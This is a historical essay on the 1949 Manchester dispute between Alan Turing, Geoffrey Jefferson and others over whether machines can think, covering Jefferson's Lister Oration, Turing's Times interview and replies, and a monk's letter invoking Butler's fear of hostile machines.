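# The Manchester mind–machine controversy of 1949 and Turing's takeover remarks of 1951

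## Computing in Manchester and the dispute over "electronic brains" before June 1949

The Manchester mind–machine controversy was a 1949 argument over whether a machine could think. It set the mathematician Alan Turing against two University of Manchester colleagues, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. In 1951 Turing went further and said in two talks that thinking machines might surpass people and take control. The 1949 argument may help explain why, since his colleagues told him then, in print and in person, what they found wrong or dangerous in his view.

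### The machine and its laboratory

Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician who had run a section at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking headquarters, took the Fielden Chair of Mathematics at Manchester in September 1945. He meant to build an electronic computer there, and in May 1946 the Royal Society approved a grant for it, which the engineer Freddie Williams later put at £30,000. *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, by Copeland and Proudfoot, quotes Williams's description of the Computing Machine Laboratory as one room in a Victorian building, with walls of brown glazed brick and "Magnetism Room" on the door. Williams and his assistant Tom Kilburn, both wartime radar engineers, built a small test machine there known as the Baby. On 21 June 1948 it became the first electronic computer to run a program held in its own memory.

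That program was 17 instructions long and did something mathematically trivial. Kilburn had designed the smallest machine he could still call a true computer. Its memory was a cathode ray tube, the device inside a television set, which held binary digits as a pattern of dots on its face. The operator entered the program digit by digit on a panel of switches and read the answer off a screen. The machine's only arithmetic operation was subtraction, but it could add two numbers by subtracting one from zero and then subtracting the result from the other. The Baby could also move numbers in and out of its store, jump to another point in the program, stop, and skip an instruction if the number it was working on was negative. Williams singled out this last ability, choosing between two paths according to the sign of a result, as what makes computers "universal".

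The group then enlarged the machine. According to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, the larger version, the prototype Mark 1, operated from April 1949 to August 1950. A commercial model from the Manchester firm Ferranti replaced it in February 1951. Turing, who joined the laboratory in 1948, specified the paper-tape input and output and devised the programming system. The larger machine had been running for about two months when reporters asked about the Manchester "brain" in June 1949.

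The machine's work was mostly number theory. Jonathan Swinton's *The Tale of Two Plaques* describes a "somewhat fake" demonstration for the BBC on Mersenne primes. Over the next year, the machine may have been used only for Turing's program on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are spread, and one problem in optics. The Riemann program finally ran in June 1950, because the machine happened to keep working from three in the afternoon until eight the next morning. None of this work looks like thought, so the quarrel of 1949 had to be about what later machines might do or what no machine could ever do.

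The men who built the computer disliked talk of brains. Geoff Tootill, who worked on the design with Williams and Kilburn, recalled long afterwards that they disliked even the word "memory", because it encouraged the idea of "machines that think". Williams and Kilburn later disagreed about what they owed to the mathematicians. Kilburn said that Newman had contributed nothing to the Baby and that Turing had become involved only once it was working, but Williams said that Newman and Turing "took us by the hand". Copeland and Proudfoot side with Williams, and the documents support them, at least on Turing. Kilburn attended Turing's lectures on computer design in London in the winter of 1946–47, and used Turing's terms in a report of December 1947.

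### The universal machine

Turing had conceived of such a machine twelve years before the Baby ran. In 1936 he described an imaginary device with an endless tape, divided into squares, and a scanner that looks at one square at a time. The scanner can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and switch between a finite number of internal states. A table of instructions fixes what it does in each case. One of his examples has four states, a to d:

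- in state a, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to b;
- in b, move right and go to c;
- in c, print 1, move right and go to d;
- in d, move right and go back to a.

The machine prints 0 1 0 1 forever, with a blank after each digit. A different table defines a machine that does a different job.

But a table is a string of symbols, so one can write it on a tape. Turing proved that a single machine, with a fixed table of its own, can read the description of any other machine from its tape and imitate it step by step. Given enough tape and time, this universal machine can carry out any procedure that a clerk could carry out by rote. A new task requires only new instructions. In a 1947 lecture, Turing called digital computers "practical versions of the universal machine". He had in mind the ACE, or Automatic Computing Engine, which he had designed at the National Physical Laboratory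 near London after the war.

If a brain, as far as its thinking goes, is a machine whose behaviour some finite table could describe, then a universal machine with enough storage and the right program can imitate it, whatever the brain is made of. Jones reports that Turing put the argument in this conditional form on the radio in 1951. It does not require brains and computers to look alike inside, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* notes that he never claimed they did. According to the same entry, he seems to have become convinced by 1945 that computable operations were enough for everything a mind does. Copeland and Proudfoot quote him as saying, of his work on the ACE, that "models of the action of the brain" interested him more than practical computing. He also told W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of self-regulating machines, that the ACE could in theory model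 any other machine without a change in its own design.

Turing's 1936 proof shows that a universal machine can imitate any other computing machine, but it gives no reason to think that the brain is a computing machine. Jefferson attacked that premise from physiology, and Polanyi attacked it from logic.

### The people

Turing was 36 when the quarrel began. He was a Reader in the mathematics department, a rank below professor, and Deputy Director of the Computing Machine Laboratory, which had no Director. His work on the German Enigma cipher was still secret, and the Royal Society did not elect him until 1951. He had attended Newman's lectures at Cambridge in 1935, where he learned of the problem he later solved with his imaginary machines. Newman brought him to Manchester in 1948, when work on the ACE had nearly stopped.

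Jefferson, born in 1886, was Professor of Neurosurgery and had been a Fellow of the Royal Society since 1947. Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had left Germany in 1933, became a Fellow in 1944 and moved to a new chair of Social Studies in 1948. Dorothy Emmet, a scholar of the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, was Professor of Philosophy, and the disputants met in her department in October 1949. J. Z. Young, a biologist from outside Manchester, was Professor of Anatomy at University College London and later corresponded with Turing about nerve cells.

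In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves points out that Jefferson, Polanyi and a third critic, the physicist Douglas Hartree, all had chairs and Royal Society fellowships while Turing had neither, and describes the three as "conservative thinkers" who tried to set boundaries to Turing's views. The label fits Hartree badly, because he had done as much as almost anyone in Britain to get computers built. He had worked on earlier calculating machinery at Manchester before the war, and in February 1946 he played a key part in winning Royal Society funding for Newman.

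### "Electronic brain"

Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain". In the autumn of 1946 Admiral Louis Mountbatten gave an address to radio engineers that newspapers reported as far away as New Zealand. The Christchurch *Press* report, *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), said he predicted a chess-playing machine and a "revolution of the mind". *The Times* had used the same heading on 1 November. The National Physical Laboratory was publicising the ACE in the same weeks, and the press also began calling that machine a brain.

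On 7 November *The Daily Telegraph* printed a report based on interviews with Turing and Hartree about the ACE. Hartree, newly Plummer Professor of Mathematical Physics at Cambridge, expected fast calculation to have vast effects on civilisation. He said the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator and could never completely replace a human brain. Turing looked forward to a time, perhaps thirty years away, when people could put a question to the machine as easily as to another person. Hartree also warned that the fashion of the past twenty years for running down human reason was "a path which leads straight to Nazism". The war in Europe had ended eighteen months before. Jefferson would raise a political worry of his own in 1949.

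On the same day *The Times* carried Hartree's protest against the term "electronic brain", but it had little effect. Two days later the *Surrey Comet*, which had talked to Turing, described the feats of "Britain's new electronic brain" in an article that Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges excerpts in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. Early in 1947 a London *Evening News* report, available on Papers Past as *Machine with a Memory*, listed Hartree himself as one of the four leading scientists working on the £125,000 "electronic brain". Maurice Wilkes, who was building a computer at Cambridge, also inflated the claims, telling a reporter in 1947 that it might solve "economic and philosophical problems too difficult for us", according to the South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*.

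Hartree returned to the matter in his book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, published in about June 1949. He wrote that "electronic brain" would suggest to a layman that the equipment could think for itself, "whereas this is just what it cannot do". Hartree held that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand and the machine follows their instructions exactly, even when the instructions call for "judgment", as when a program takes one path or another depending on a result. He had since found the same point in Ada Lovelace's writing, a century earlier, about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

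Turing would later make this famous as "Lady Lovelace's objection", but Hartree's version was narrower than the name suggests. He said that equipment which could learn, and so think for itself, might well be possible, and he called the question "stimulating and exciting". He denied only that any machine built or planned at the time could do this. He was well informed, having attended two of Turing's lectures on the ACE in January 1947, and a copy of his notes is in the Turing Archive (*AMT/B/2*). He and Turing hardly differed about the machines of the day, but they disagreed about how much to expect of later ones and what the public should hear in the meantime.

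Turing had replied as early as February 1947 that a machine might learn from experience. Gonçalves believes that Hartree's challenge helped to turn him towards learning, because no surviving text of Turing's mentions it before November 1946. But Copeland and Proudfoot say that he discussed machine learning with colleagues at Bletchley Park during the war. He also circulated a typescript on machine intelligence there, now lost. Because that typescript might have mentioned learning, its absence from the surviving texts is weak evidence, and Hartree may have prompted Turing to raise an idea he already had. The two men continued to disagree until 1951, the year in which Gonçalves ends his history of their dispute in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*.

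In October 1948, four months after the Baby's first run, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener had met Turing in the spring of 1947 and cited his work of 1936. He wrote that the logic of the machine resembles human logic, and he thought that a machine might also have "a more eminently human characteristic", the ability to learn. Gonçalves suggests that Hartree's passage of 1949 was in part an answer to this, and he reads the title of Jefferson's lecture, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", as a response to Wiener and to the computer projects, especially the one at Manchester. Turing had made his fullest case to date in a 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", but the director of the National Physical Laboratory had judged it "not suitable for publication". In the spring of 1949, British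 critics of the thinking machine could therefore draw on Wiener and the newspapers, but on very little by Turing himself.

### Dates

The starting date of the controversy is partly a matter of choice. Gonçalves's doctoral thesis, *Machines will think* (2020), dates it to June 1949, while his *Can machines think?* dates it to the interviews of November 1946. The table follows the longer span. The thesis gives only an approximate date, "c. 1951", for the talk for the '51 Society, a Manchester discussion group and BBC radio programme.

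| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 November 1946 | *The Daily Telegraph* reports its interviews with Turing and Hartree; *The Times* carries Hartree's protest against "electronic brain" |
| February 1947 | Turing lectures on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society |
| 21 June 1948 | The Manchester Baby runs its first program |
| Summer 1948 | Turing writes "Intelligent Machinery" |
| October 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
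| April 1949 | The enlarged Manchester machine starts work |
| About June 1949 | Hartree publishes *Calculating Instruments and Machines* |
| 9 June 1949 | Jefferson gives the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London |
| 10–11 June 1949 | *The Times* reports the oration and, a day later, Turing's reply |
| 25 June 1949 | The *British Medical Journal* prints the oration |
| 27 October 1949 | Seminar on the mind and the computing machine in the Manchester philosophy department |
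| December 1949 | Turing, Newman, Jefferson, Polanyi, Young and others spend another evening on the question |
| October 1950 | *Mind* publishes Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" |
| About 1951 | Turing's talk for the '51 Society, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" |
| 15 May 1951 | The BBC broadcasts Turing's "Can Digital Computers Think?" |
| 14 January 1952 | The BBC broadcasts a discussion between Turing, Newman, Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite |

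## Jefferson's printed lecture against mechanical minds

Jefferson gave "The Mind of Mechanical Man" at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, in London, on 9 June 1949. The title of the printed version, as recorded in the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/44*, gives this place and date. Some accounts put the lecture in Manchester, where he worked. The web page *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain*, for instance, illustrates the event with a map of that city. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) describes the lecture as an address to the College's members marking his receipt of the Lister Medal. The *British Medical Journal* published the text sixteen days after the lecture.

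Most later writers know the lecture for one passage, about a sonnet, on its last page. Earlier, Jefferson welcomed mathematicians' and physicists' interest in the brain and accepted that electronic machines resemble nervous systems in some respects, but he objected to treating this resemblance as identity.

### Descartes, nerves and valves

Jefferson went back to Descartes, who in 1637 had asked how one could tell a well-made automaton from a living creature. Descartes thought that nobody could tell a machine with the shape and organs of a monkey from a real monkey, but that speech would reveal a machine in the shape of a man. A builder might make it cry out when touched in a certain spot, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence. It would also fail at some ordinary tasks, however well it did others, because each action would need its own arrangement of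 parts, whereas reason serves for all occasions. A parrot has the same defect in speech, since it repeats the words people have taught it and never uses them to express a thought of its own.

The argument about special arrangements had lost much of its force by 1949, because a universal machine needs new instructions for a new task but no new parts. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) makes this point about digital computers in general. Turing had not shown that any set of instructions would enable a machine to hold a conversation, but critics could no longer argue that a machine must fail because no builder could fit enough separate mechanisms into one body.

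Jefferson agreed with the engineers on some points about nerve cells. A nerve fibre carries a full impulse or none at all, and a valve, the vacuum tube that early computers used as a switch, is likewise either on or off. He thought electronic apparatus could probably parallel the simpler work of the nerves and spinal cord, including feedback, in which the result of one movement corrects the next. But he did not believe this brought anyone closer to explaining thought, and he thought physicists greatly underestimated how varied and complex nervous tissue is.

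Jefferson also compared the computer to an injured spinal cord, which he knew from his work. When an injury severs the cord, the part below still produces reflexes, so a leg may draw back from a pinprick the patient cannot feel. No doctor says that the cells below the injury are thinking, and Jefferson saw no better reason to say it of a computer's parts. "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language," he told the surgeons, in a sentence Copeland quotes in his introduction to the later radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). The comparison shows that nervous tissue can respond usefully without thought or feeling, but not that a large system of valves could never think, since no single brain cell thinks either.

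Turing accepted much of the physiology. He wrote in 1950 that chemical events are at least as important as electrical ones in the nervous system, and he called the use of electricity in both brains and computers "a very superficial similarity". Babbage's Analytical Engine, if finished, would have been a digital computer made of wheels and cards. Turing was interested in similarities in what the parts do together, so the difference in material between a nerve cell and a valve does not weaken his argument.

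The difference in scale was more awkward for him. Turing put the Manchester machine's storage at about 165,000 binary digits. He guessed that a computer would need about a billion, some 6,000 times as many, to do well in the imitation game. In this test of his, a questioner must tell a machine from a person by written answers alone. He expected computers to reach that level in about fifty years.

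Turing also predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He did not mention Jefferson at this point, but the prediction is a direct answer to Jefferson's complaint about wireless valves. Jefferson defended the ordinary meaning of "think", whereas Turing expected it to change and thought that a survey of how people currently used the word could not settle whether machines think.

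### The tortoise and the glands

William Grey Walter, a British physiologist, built electromechanical tortoises that looked much more alive than a computer. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, dates their design and construction to 1949. Each ran about the floor on wheels, steering by light and touch, with two valves for a nervous system. Grey Walter belonged to the circle excited by Wiener's *Cybernetics*. According to Boden, in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, he was an early member of the Ratio Club, a London dining club whose invitation letter referred to people who had had Wiener's ideas before his book came out.

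Jefferson imagined such a toy shrinking from bright light, cold and loud noise. He said a skilful demonstrator might persuade credulous people that it was a real tortoise, but another tortoise would soon find it "a disappointing mate". The second tortoise would expect more of the toy than people watching from across a room, and so would discover what was missing. This is a strong argument against trusting quick demonstrations, but the toy fails because its behaviour is incomplete, so the example doesn't help us judge a machine whose behaviour is complete.

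Jefferson also argued that nobody can explain an animal or a man from the nerves alone, because hormones complicate what the nerves do and emotion colours thought. Hormones travel in the blood to the whole body and may change behaviour for weeks or for a season. He mentioned the strange conduct that sex hormones bring about in migrating fish. An observer with a complete wiring diagram of a fish's brain could not use it to predict when the fish will set off upstream. On this view, an engineer who copied the wiring but left out the glands would have copied only part of what makes the animal act.

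Gonçalves believes that this passage influenced Turing's test. Turing first described the imitation game without a machine. A man pretends in writing to be a woman, and a questioner tries to find him out. Jefferson had linked the behaviour of the sexes to their hormones. If a man can give a woman's answers well enough to deceive a questioner, at least some of that behaviour does not depend on a woman's hormones, and a machine with no hormones might manage it too.

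The evidence for this attractive idea is indirect. Turing does not mention hormones in his paper. In his introduction to it, Copeland explains the game between the man and the woman more simply, as a way of scoring the machine, which does well if questioners misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man. He also notes that in later descriptions of the test, Turing had the machine imitate a man or simply a brain. Even if Gonçalves is right, the game would answer Jefferson only about behaviour, because the man who writes as a woman still has his own glands and feelings.

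### The sonnet

Jefferson thought that language sets human beings apart. He allowed that a machine might solve problems in logic, but held that in typing out its answers it would do no more than a telegraph does. In his view, a machine would be only a cleverer parrot, and not a user of language, unless it formed its own ideas and found the words for them.

In a famous passage, Jefferson therefore refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could produce a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and not by a chance arrangement of symbols. It would have to "not only write it but know that it had written it". He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fuse, enjoy flattery, suffer over its mistakes, be charmed by sex, or be angry when it cannot get what it wants. It might signal such feelings artificially, which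 he called an easy contrivance.

In the sentence about the sonnet, Jefferson set a condition that a machine might one day meet, but with the list of feelings in the same passage he ruled out in advance that any machine could meet it. He made three claims throughout the lecture and supported some better than others.

Jefferson was right that the machines of 1949 did not think, and nobody in the dispute said otherwise. Hartree wrote the same in a book that appeared that month. Turing explained in 1950 that he was asking whether some imaginable computer would do well in his game, not whether the computers then available would.

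Jefferson also claimed that outward performance is not enough. He cited cases where the right output has the wrong cause: a parrot's sentence, a reflex below a spinal injury, and a line of verse produced by symbols falling at random. These cases do show that a short performance can mislead. But further questions would expose the parrot, and the random symbols would soon stop making sense. Jefferson needed a further argument to show that no performance, however long and varied, could ever be enough, and he did not give one.

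Jefferson's boldest claim was that no mechanism could feel. The physiology of hormones and emotion, which he cited in support, shows how feeling arises in animals and people, and that computers lack the equipment involved. It doesn't show that no other equipment could produce feeling. Glands are also physical, so if "mechanism" covers everything that works by physical causes, the human body is a mechanism that feels. Jefferson could save his claim by holding that the mind is not physical at all, but he would then be assuming the main point in dispute. At the Manchester seminar in October he said that mechanical terms might do for bodily functions but not for "Mind", and Blum (2010), in *Michael Polanyi*, calls his position "naïve dualism".

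Jefferson also worried about how the idea of a thinking machine would affect people who believed it. He thought it suited certain political dogmas hostile to human happiness, and eroded religious beliefs that had guided people's conduct and given many of them peace of mind. Hartree had expressed a similar fear in 1946, when he said that belittling human reason led to Nazism. Both men were thinking of the harm that people would do to themselves and one another through a low opinion of the human mind.

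This bears on how freely scientists ought to discuss machine thought, but not on whether it is possible, since a belief may do harm and still be true. Turing favoured open discussion, and after setting out his forecasts in 1950 he added that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs".

### Turing's reply of 1950

Turing gave *The Times* a short answer within a day or so of the lecture. Sixteen months later he published a considered reply in *Mind*, where he quoted the passage about the sonnet and called it the argument from consciousness. Blum finds it interesting that Turing named Jefferson, because in the minutes of the October seminar Dorothy Emmet, not Jefferson, asks whether consciousness is what separates people from machines. But Turing was answering Jefferson's printed lecture, so he had good reason to name him.

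Read strictly, Jefferson's demand means that a sonnet counts as evidence of thought only if the writer felt something, and that nothing the writer says can prove the feeling. On that reading, Turing replied, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. The machine could describe its feelings, but no one else would have reason to take any notice. The same is true of people, so each person could be certain only of his own mind, a position philosophers call solipsism. Turing granted that this might be the most logical view to hold, though it makes conversation difficult. In practice, he wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist and supposed that he would accept the imitation game instead.

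Turing then pointed out that examiners already use something like the game in oral examinations, where they question a candidate to find out whether he understands a subject or has learnt it like a parrot. He imagined such an examination for a machine whose sonnet begins, like Shakespeare's eighteenth, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day".

The examiner first asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine correctly replies that it would not scan, because the line would be a syllable short. This shows some knowledge of metre. The examiner then offers "a winter's day", which does scan. The machine agrees, but objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. This answer requires some knowledge of what people like to hear and what a love poem is for.

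The examiner then tries to catch the machine out by asking whether Mr Pickwick, the kindly old gentleman of Dickens's novel, reminds it of Christmas. The machine says that in a way he does. The examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine replies that he cannot be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and Christmas is special. Its reply implies that the examiner's statement is true but misses the point, and that he knows this.

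The machine can give reasons for its choice of a word and defend them against objections that nobody could have listed beforehand. Neither a parrot nor symbols falling by chance could do this. If knowing that it has written the sonnet means being able to discuss the poem as its own work, the machine passes. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such good answers an "easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on.

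Jefferson had also required that the sonnet come from felt emotions, but the dialogue does not show whether the machine felt any. The machine's answers all concern words, Mr Pickwick, or what other people would like. The examiner never asks whether it felt anything when it wrote the line, and neither a yes nor a no would settle the question. Turing's argument about feeling rests entirely on the comparison with other people, whose feelings we cannot inspect either.

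The two cases are less alike than he made them look. Each of us knows from our own case that thoughts and feelings go with a human body, and other people have the same kind of body, with the same nerves and glands, and much the same upbringing. Readers of a man's love poem have both the poem and this shared nature as grounds for thinking that he felt something, while readers of a machine's poem have only the poem. A critic can therefore credit other people with feelings and doubt the machine's without being a solipsist. Jefferson's remarks on hormones are the kind of evidence such a critic would want, although Jefferson did not use them this way.

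We do accept that a man thinks without examining his glands, as Turing might have answered. But an oral examiner assumes that the candidate has a mind and tests only whether he understands the subject, while the two sides disagree about whether a machine can have a mind. Turing also designed the game to exclude the body. The questioner sits in another room and reads typewritten answers, and Turing saw an advantage in drawing "a fairly sharp line" between what a man can do with his body and what he can do with his mind. Jefferson denied that there was such a line. If emotion colours all human thought and hormones drive emotion, a test that excludes the body may also exclude part of the thinking.

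A sonnet is an odd thing to insist on, however, as one of Turing's own examples shows. His specimen questions for the game include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the answer is "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Plenty of people would say the same, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

Later critics of Turing raised the worry about contrivances again. Wolfe Mays, a Manchester philosopher who had attended the October seminar, wrote in the journal *Philosophy* in 1952 that if a machine said "I feel toothache", we would not take the words as we would from a person, and might suppose that it had a gramophone record inside. He said that such words stand for a private experience, which we refuse to attribute to machines. Mays accurately described how most people would react, but he also needed to show that they would be right.

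In 1956 the Americans Claude Shannon and John McCarthy gave a stronger version of this objection. They imagined a machine with a vast but finite table listing a suitable response to every possible run of inputs. For a conversation of limited length, the table would include the whole exchange about the sonnet and Mr Pickwick. The machine would only look up its answers, yet no examiner could tell it from a person. Copeland, introducing Turing's paper, replies that nobody could store or search such a large table in practice. He adds that Turing offered the game as a criterion of thinking, not a definition, so a merely conceivable counterexample does not refute him.

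This seems a fair defence of the game as a practical test. It also partly supports Jefferson, since it treats perfect performance without thought as conceivable. In practice, long and searching conversation may be very good evidence of understanding. It is weaker evidence of feeling, because people can discuss a winter's day sensibly whatever they feel about winter.

Turing wrote that he did not want to suggest that there was no mystery about consciousness, and he mentioned a paradox in any attempt to locate it. Jefferson had published an article on Descartes and the location of the soul in September 1949, and an offprint of it is in the same envelope in the Turing Archive as Turing's copy of the lecture. Turing thought he could answer his question about machines without first solving the mysteries of consciousness. That is reasonable if the question is whether a machine could understand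 a sonnet, but Jefferson had asked whether a machine could mean what it wrote in one.

### Jefferson in 1952 and 1960

Jefferson kept arguing after he retired from his chair in 1951. In January 1952 he joined Turing, Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite in the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, where, in Copeland's words, he took "numerous pot shots" at the idea that machines could think. Polanyi made notes at a lecture Jefferson gave a month later. Blum prints these notes, which are headed "Jefferson's last lecture", from Polanyi's papers in Chicago.

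According to these notes, Jefferson now allowed that machines do thinking "of a sort". In 1949 he had despaired of language when people said that valves think, so this is a real concession about the word. Its size is hard to judge, because the notes are brief and were written by Polanyi. But Polanyi also believed that minds differ from machines, so he had little reason to exaggerate what Jefferson had yielded to Turing. Turing could have accepted the phrase, since he had acknowledged, as a difficulty for his own test, that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does.

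There is no sign that Jefferson made a similar concession about feeling. In a passage published in 1960, which Blum quotes, he regretted that the feelings had no "special abodes in the brain" and had come to count as fictitious entities. He also wrote a postscript to the lecture that year, part of which appears in an online bibliography of medical history under *The mind of mechanical man*. In it he said he believed his was the first paper by a neurologist faced with the new machines, and he called the paper "a protest against jumping to conclusions", which is milder than the 1949 text. That description fits his remarks about the computers of the day and hasty comparisons with the brain, but it hardly covers his statement that no mechanism could feel.

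The postscript is affectionate about Turing, who had died in 1954, but not very accurate about his views. Jefferson wrote that his friend had "believed passionately" that computers had all but solved the problem of mind and brain at a stroke. In print, Turing had said that machines would need another fifty years, and he had left the mystery of consciousness open. He may well have been less cautious in conversation.

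Jefferson also remembered Turing telling him that a machine might not write a sonnet that Jefferson could understand, but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy. Turing had made a similar joke to *The Times* in June 1949. The joke assumes that a machine can enjoy a poem, which Jefferson had said no mechanism could do.

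## The Times reports, Turing's interview and the published replies

*The Times* reported Jefferson's lecture on Friday 10 June 1949, the day after he gave it. According to *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), the report appeared on page 2 under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man" and prominently featured the demand for a sonnet. The *British Medical Journal* published the lecture fifteen days later. Until then, people who had not heard Jefferson could react only to the newspaper's summary or to what Turing said when the newspaper asked him for a comment.

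| Date | Place | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 10 June | *The Times*, p. 2 | "No Mind For Mechanical Man", a report of the lecture |
| Saturday 11 June | *The Times*, p. 4 | "Calculus to Sonnet", with Turing's interview |
| Tuesday 14 June | *The Times*, p. 5 | Letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, under "The Mechanical Brain" |
| Tuesday 14 June | *The Times* | Letter from Newman on computing machines |
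| Friday 24 June | Private letter | Lyn Irvine to Antoinette Esher |
| Saturday 25 June | *British Medical Journal*, pp. 1105, 1129 and 1133 | Jefferson's lecture, an editorial and a note by Newman |

Turing gave his interview by telephone on the Friday. Lyn Irvine, a literary critic and Newman's wife, described how it came about in a letter to her friend Antoinette Esher, which Gonçalves's thesis quotes in part. Turing had no telephone, so *The Times* sent him a telegram asking him to ring its office, and a reporter questioned him when he did. Newman, the more obvious person to ask, was flying back from Belfast that day.

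Turing's nephew Dermot Turing gave a different account at a conference many years later. According to Information Age, he said his uncle took the call because he was the only one in the office, and "nearly got fired" for what he said. Irvine's account of the call is more reliable because she knew both Turing and Newman and wrote within a fortnight. Her letter mentions a good deal of annoyance but no threat to Turing's job. Information Age also misquotes Turing's prediction that machines would "compete on equal terms" with people, replacing "compete" with "compute". This changes his claim, since nobody in 1949 doubted that machines could compute.

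### What Turing told the reporter

Turing began by saying that what the machine had done so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come" and only the shadow of what was going to be. These words now appear on the £50 note that carries his portrait (New Statesman, 2019). Nobody could check the forecast, because he named neither a task nor a date. He added that people would need some experience with the machine before they really knew what it could do. This was hard to dispute, since the enlarged Manchester machine had been running for only about two months.

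He then made his boldest claim. He said it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities, but he did not see why the machine should not enter any of the fields "normally covered by the human intellect, and eventually compete on equal terms". This is also a forecast, though a guarded one, because he claimed only to know of no obstacle and left anyone who disagreed to name one. He gave no date beyond "eventually", whereas he had suggested thirty years in 1946 and would allow fifty in 1950.

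The claim also stops at equality. Nothing in the interview suggests that machines would surpass people, turn against them or rule them.

The wording was easy to misunderstand, because "it" would normally mean the Manchester machine. Turing cannot have meant that machine, because its storage was thousands of times too small by his own later estimate. He meant later, larger machines of the same general kind, but newspaper readers had no way of knowing this. They could easily have thought a mathematician was claiming that the existing machine, a roomful of valves that tested prime numbers, could match the whole of human intellect.

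Turing said of Jefferson's example, "I do not think you can even draw the line about sonnets." He meant this seriously, and it follows from what he had just said about every field of the intellect. He then joked that the comparison was perhaps "a little bit unfair" because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

Turing's joke contains an argument against making people the judges of the machine's poem, as Jefferson had done. Poets write for readers who have much the same bodies and attachments as they do, and a machine writing from its own experience, if it had any, would be writing about something else. If people found its poem dull, that wouldn't prove the poem was bad, just as an Englishman's boredom with a Hungarian poem doesn't prove that the Hungarian poem is bad. Jefferson had reasoned similarly about the toy tortoise when he said that a second tortoise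 would be harder to satisfy than the people watching. Turing may not have known this when he spoke to the reporter, because the lecture was not yet in print.

But the argument makes Turing's claim about sonnets very hard to test. If people cannot judge a machine's poetry, they cannot tell a good machine sonnet from nonsense. A critic could fairly reply that a machine producing nonsense had written nothing. The imaginary oral examination in Turing's 1950 paper avoids this difficulty because a human examiner questions the machine about its sonnet in terms any reader can follow.

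The interview ended with a statement about the laboratory, which the reporter paraphrased. Turing said that the University was "really interested" in investigating the possibilities of machines for their own sake. Its research would aim to find out how much intellectual activity a machine was capable of, and "to what extent it could think for itself".

Here Turing presented the work as an existing programme and spoke for his colleagues as well as himself. Hodges writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that this was "in no way the official purpose" of the laboratory, and that it contradicted anything Newman or Williams would have said. The Royal Society had given Newman money to build a computer, and Williams's engineers disliked all talk of thinking machines. Turing was describing his own interests, but because he was Deputy Director, a reporter had every reason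 to take his words as the laboratory's policy.

The phrase "think for itself" made things worse, because Hartree's book, published that month, denied that any existing machine could do so. Turing may not have been answering Hartree, and the phrase may have been the reporter's. Wolfe Mays remembered it when he replied to Turing's 1950 paper. Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who edited *Mind*, had asked Mays for the reply in the summer of 1950 but, by Mays's account, rejected it as too polemical. When it appeared in *Philosophy* in 1952, it opened by recalling that *The Times* had quoted Turing on how far a machine could think for itself. Mays treated the whole 1950 paper as a development of that remark.

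The reporter added that Jefferson's lecture had "disclosed" news of the experiments, as if Manchester had been keeping them quiet. They were not secret, since *Nature* had published an announcement of the Baby in September 1948 and Jefferson thanked Williams in his lecture for help with the subject. Still, a reader of the piece would have gathered that a university was running experiments on whether machines could think, and that the public had found out by accident.

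### Trethowan's letter

On 14 June *The Times* printed a letter from Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey. Hodges found the letter while writing his biography of Turing, and Gonçalves quotes its main sentences. Trethowan called on "responsible scientists" to "be quick to dissociate themselves" from Turing's programme. He had taken the reporter's last paragraph literally. If Hodges is right about the laboratory's purpose, it had no such programme, though Turing had spoken as if it did.

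The charge of irresponsibility against Turing lasted. Hodges later found in him "the proud irresponsibility of pure science", which Gonçalves reads as an echo of Trethowan, but Hodges could have reached the same opinion from other evidence.

Trethowan then argued that the prospect ought to alarm even people who shared none of his beliefs. "Even our dialectical materialists", he wrote, would need to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians, against the possible hostility of the machines". Dialectical materialists, who followed the official philosophy of Soviet communism, believed that mind arises from matter. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the Erewhonians destroy their machines for fear that machines will come to rule them. Turing later cited the novel in his talk for the '51 Society.

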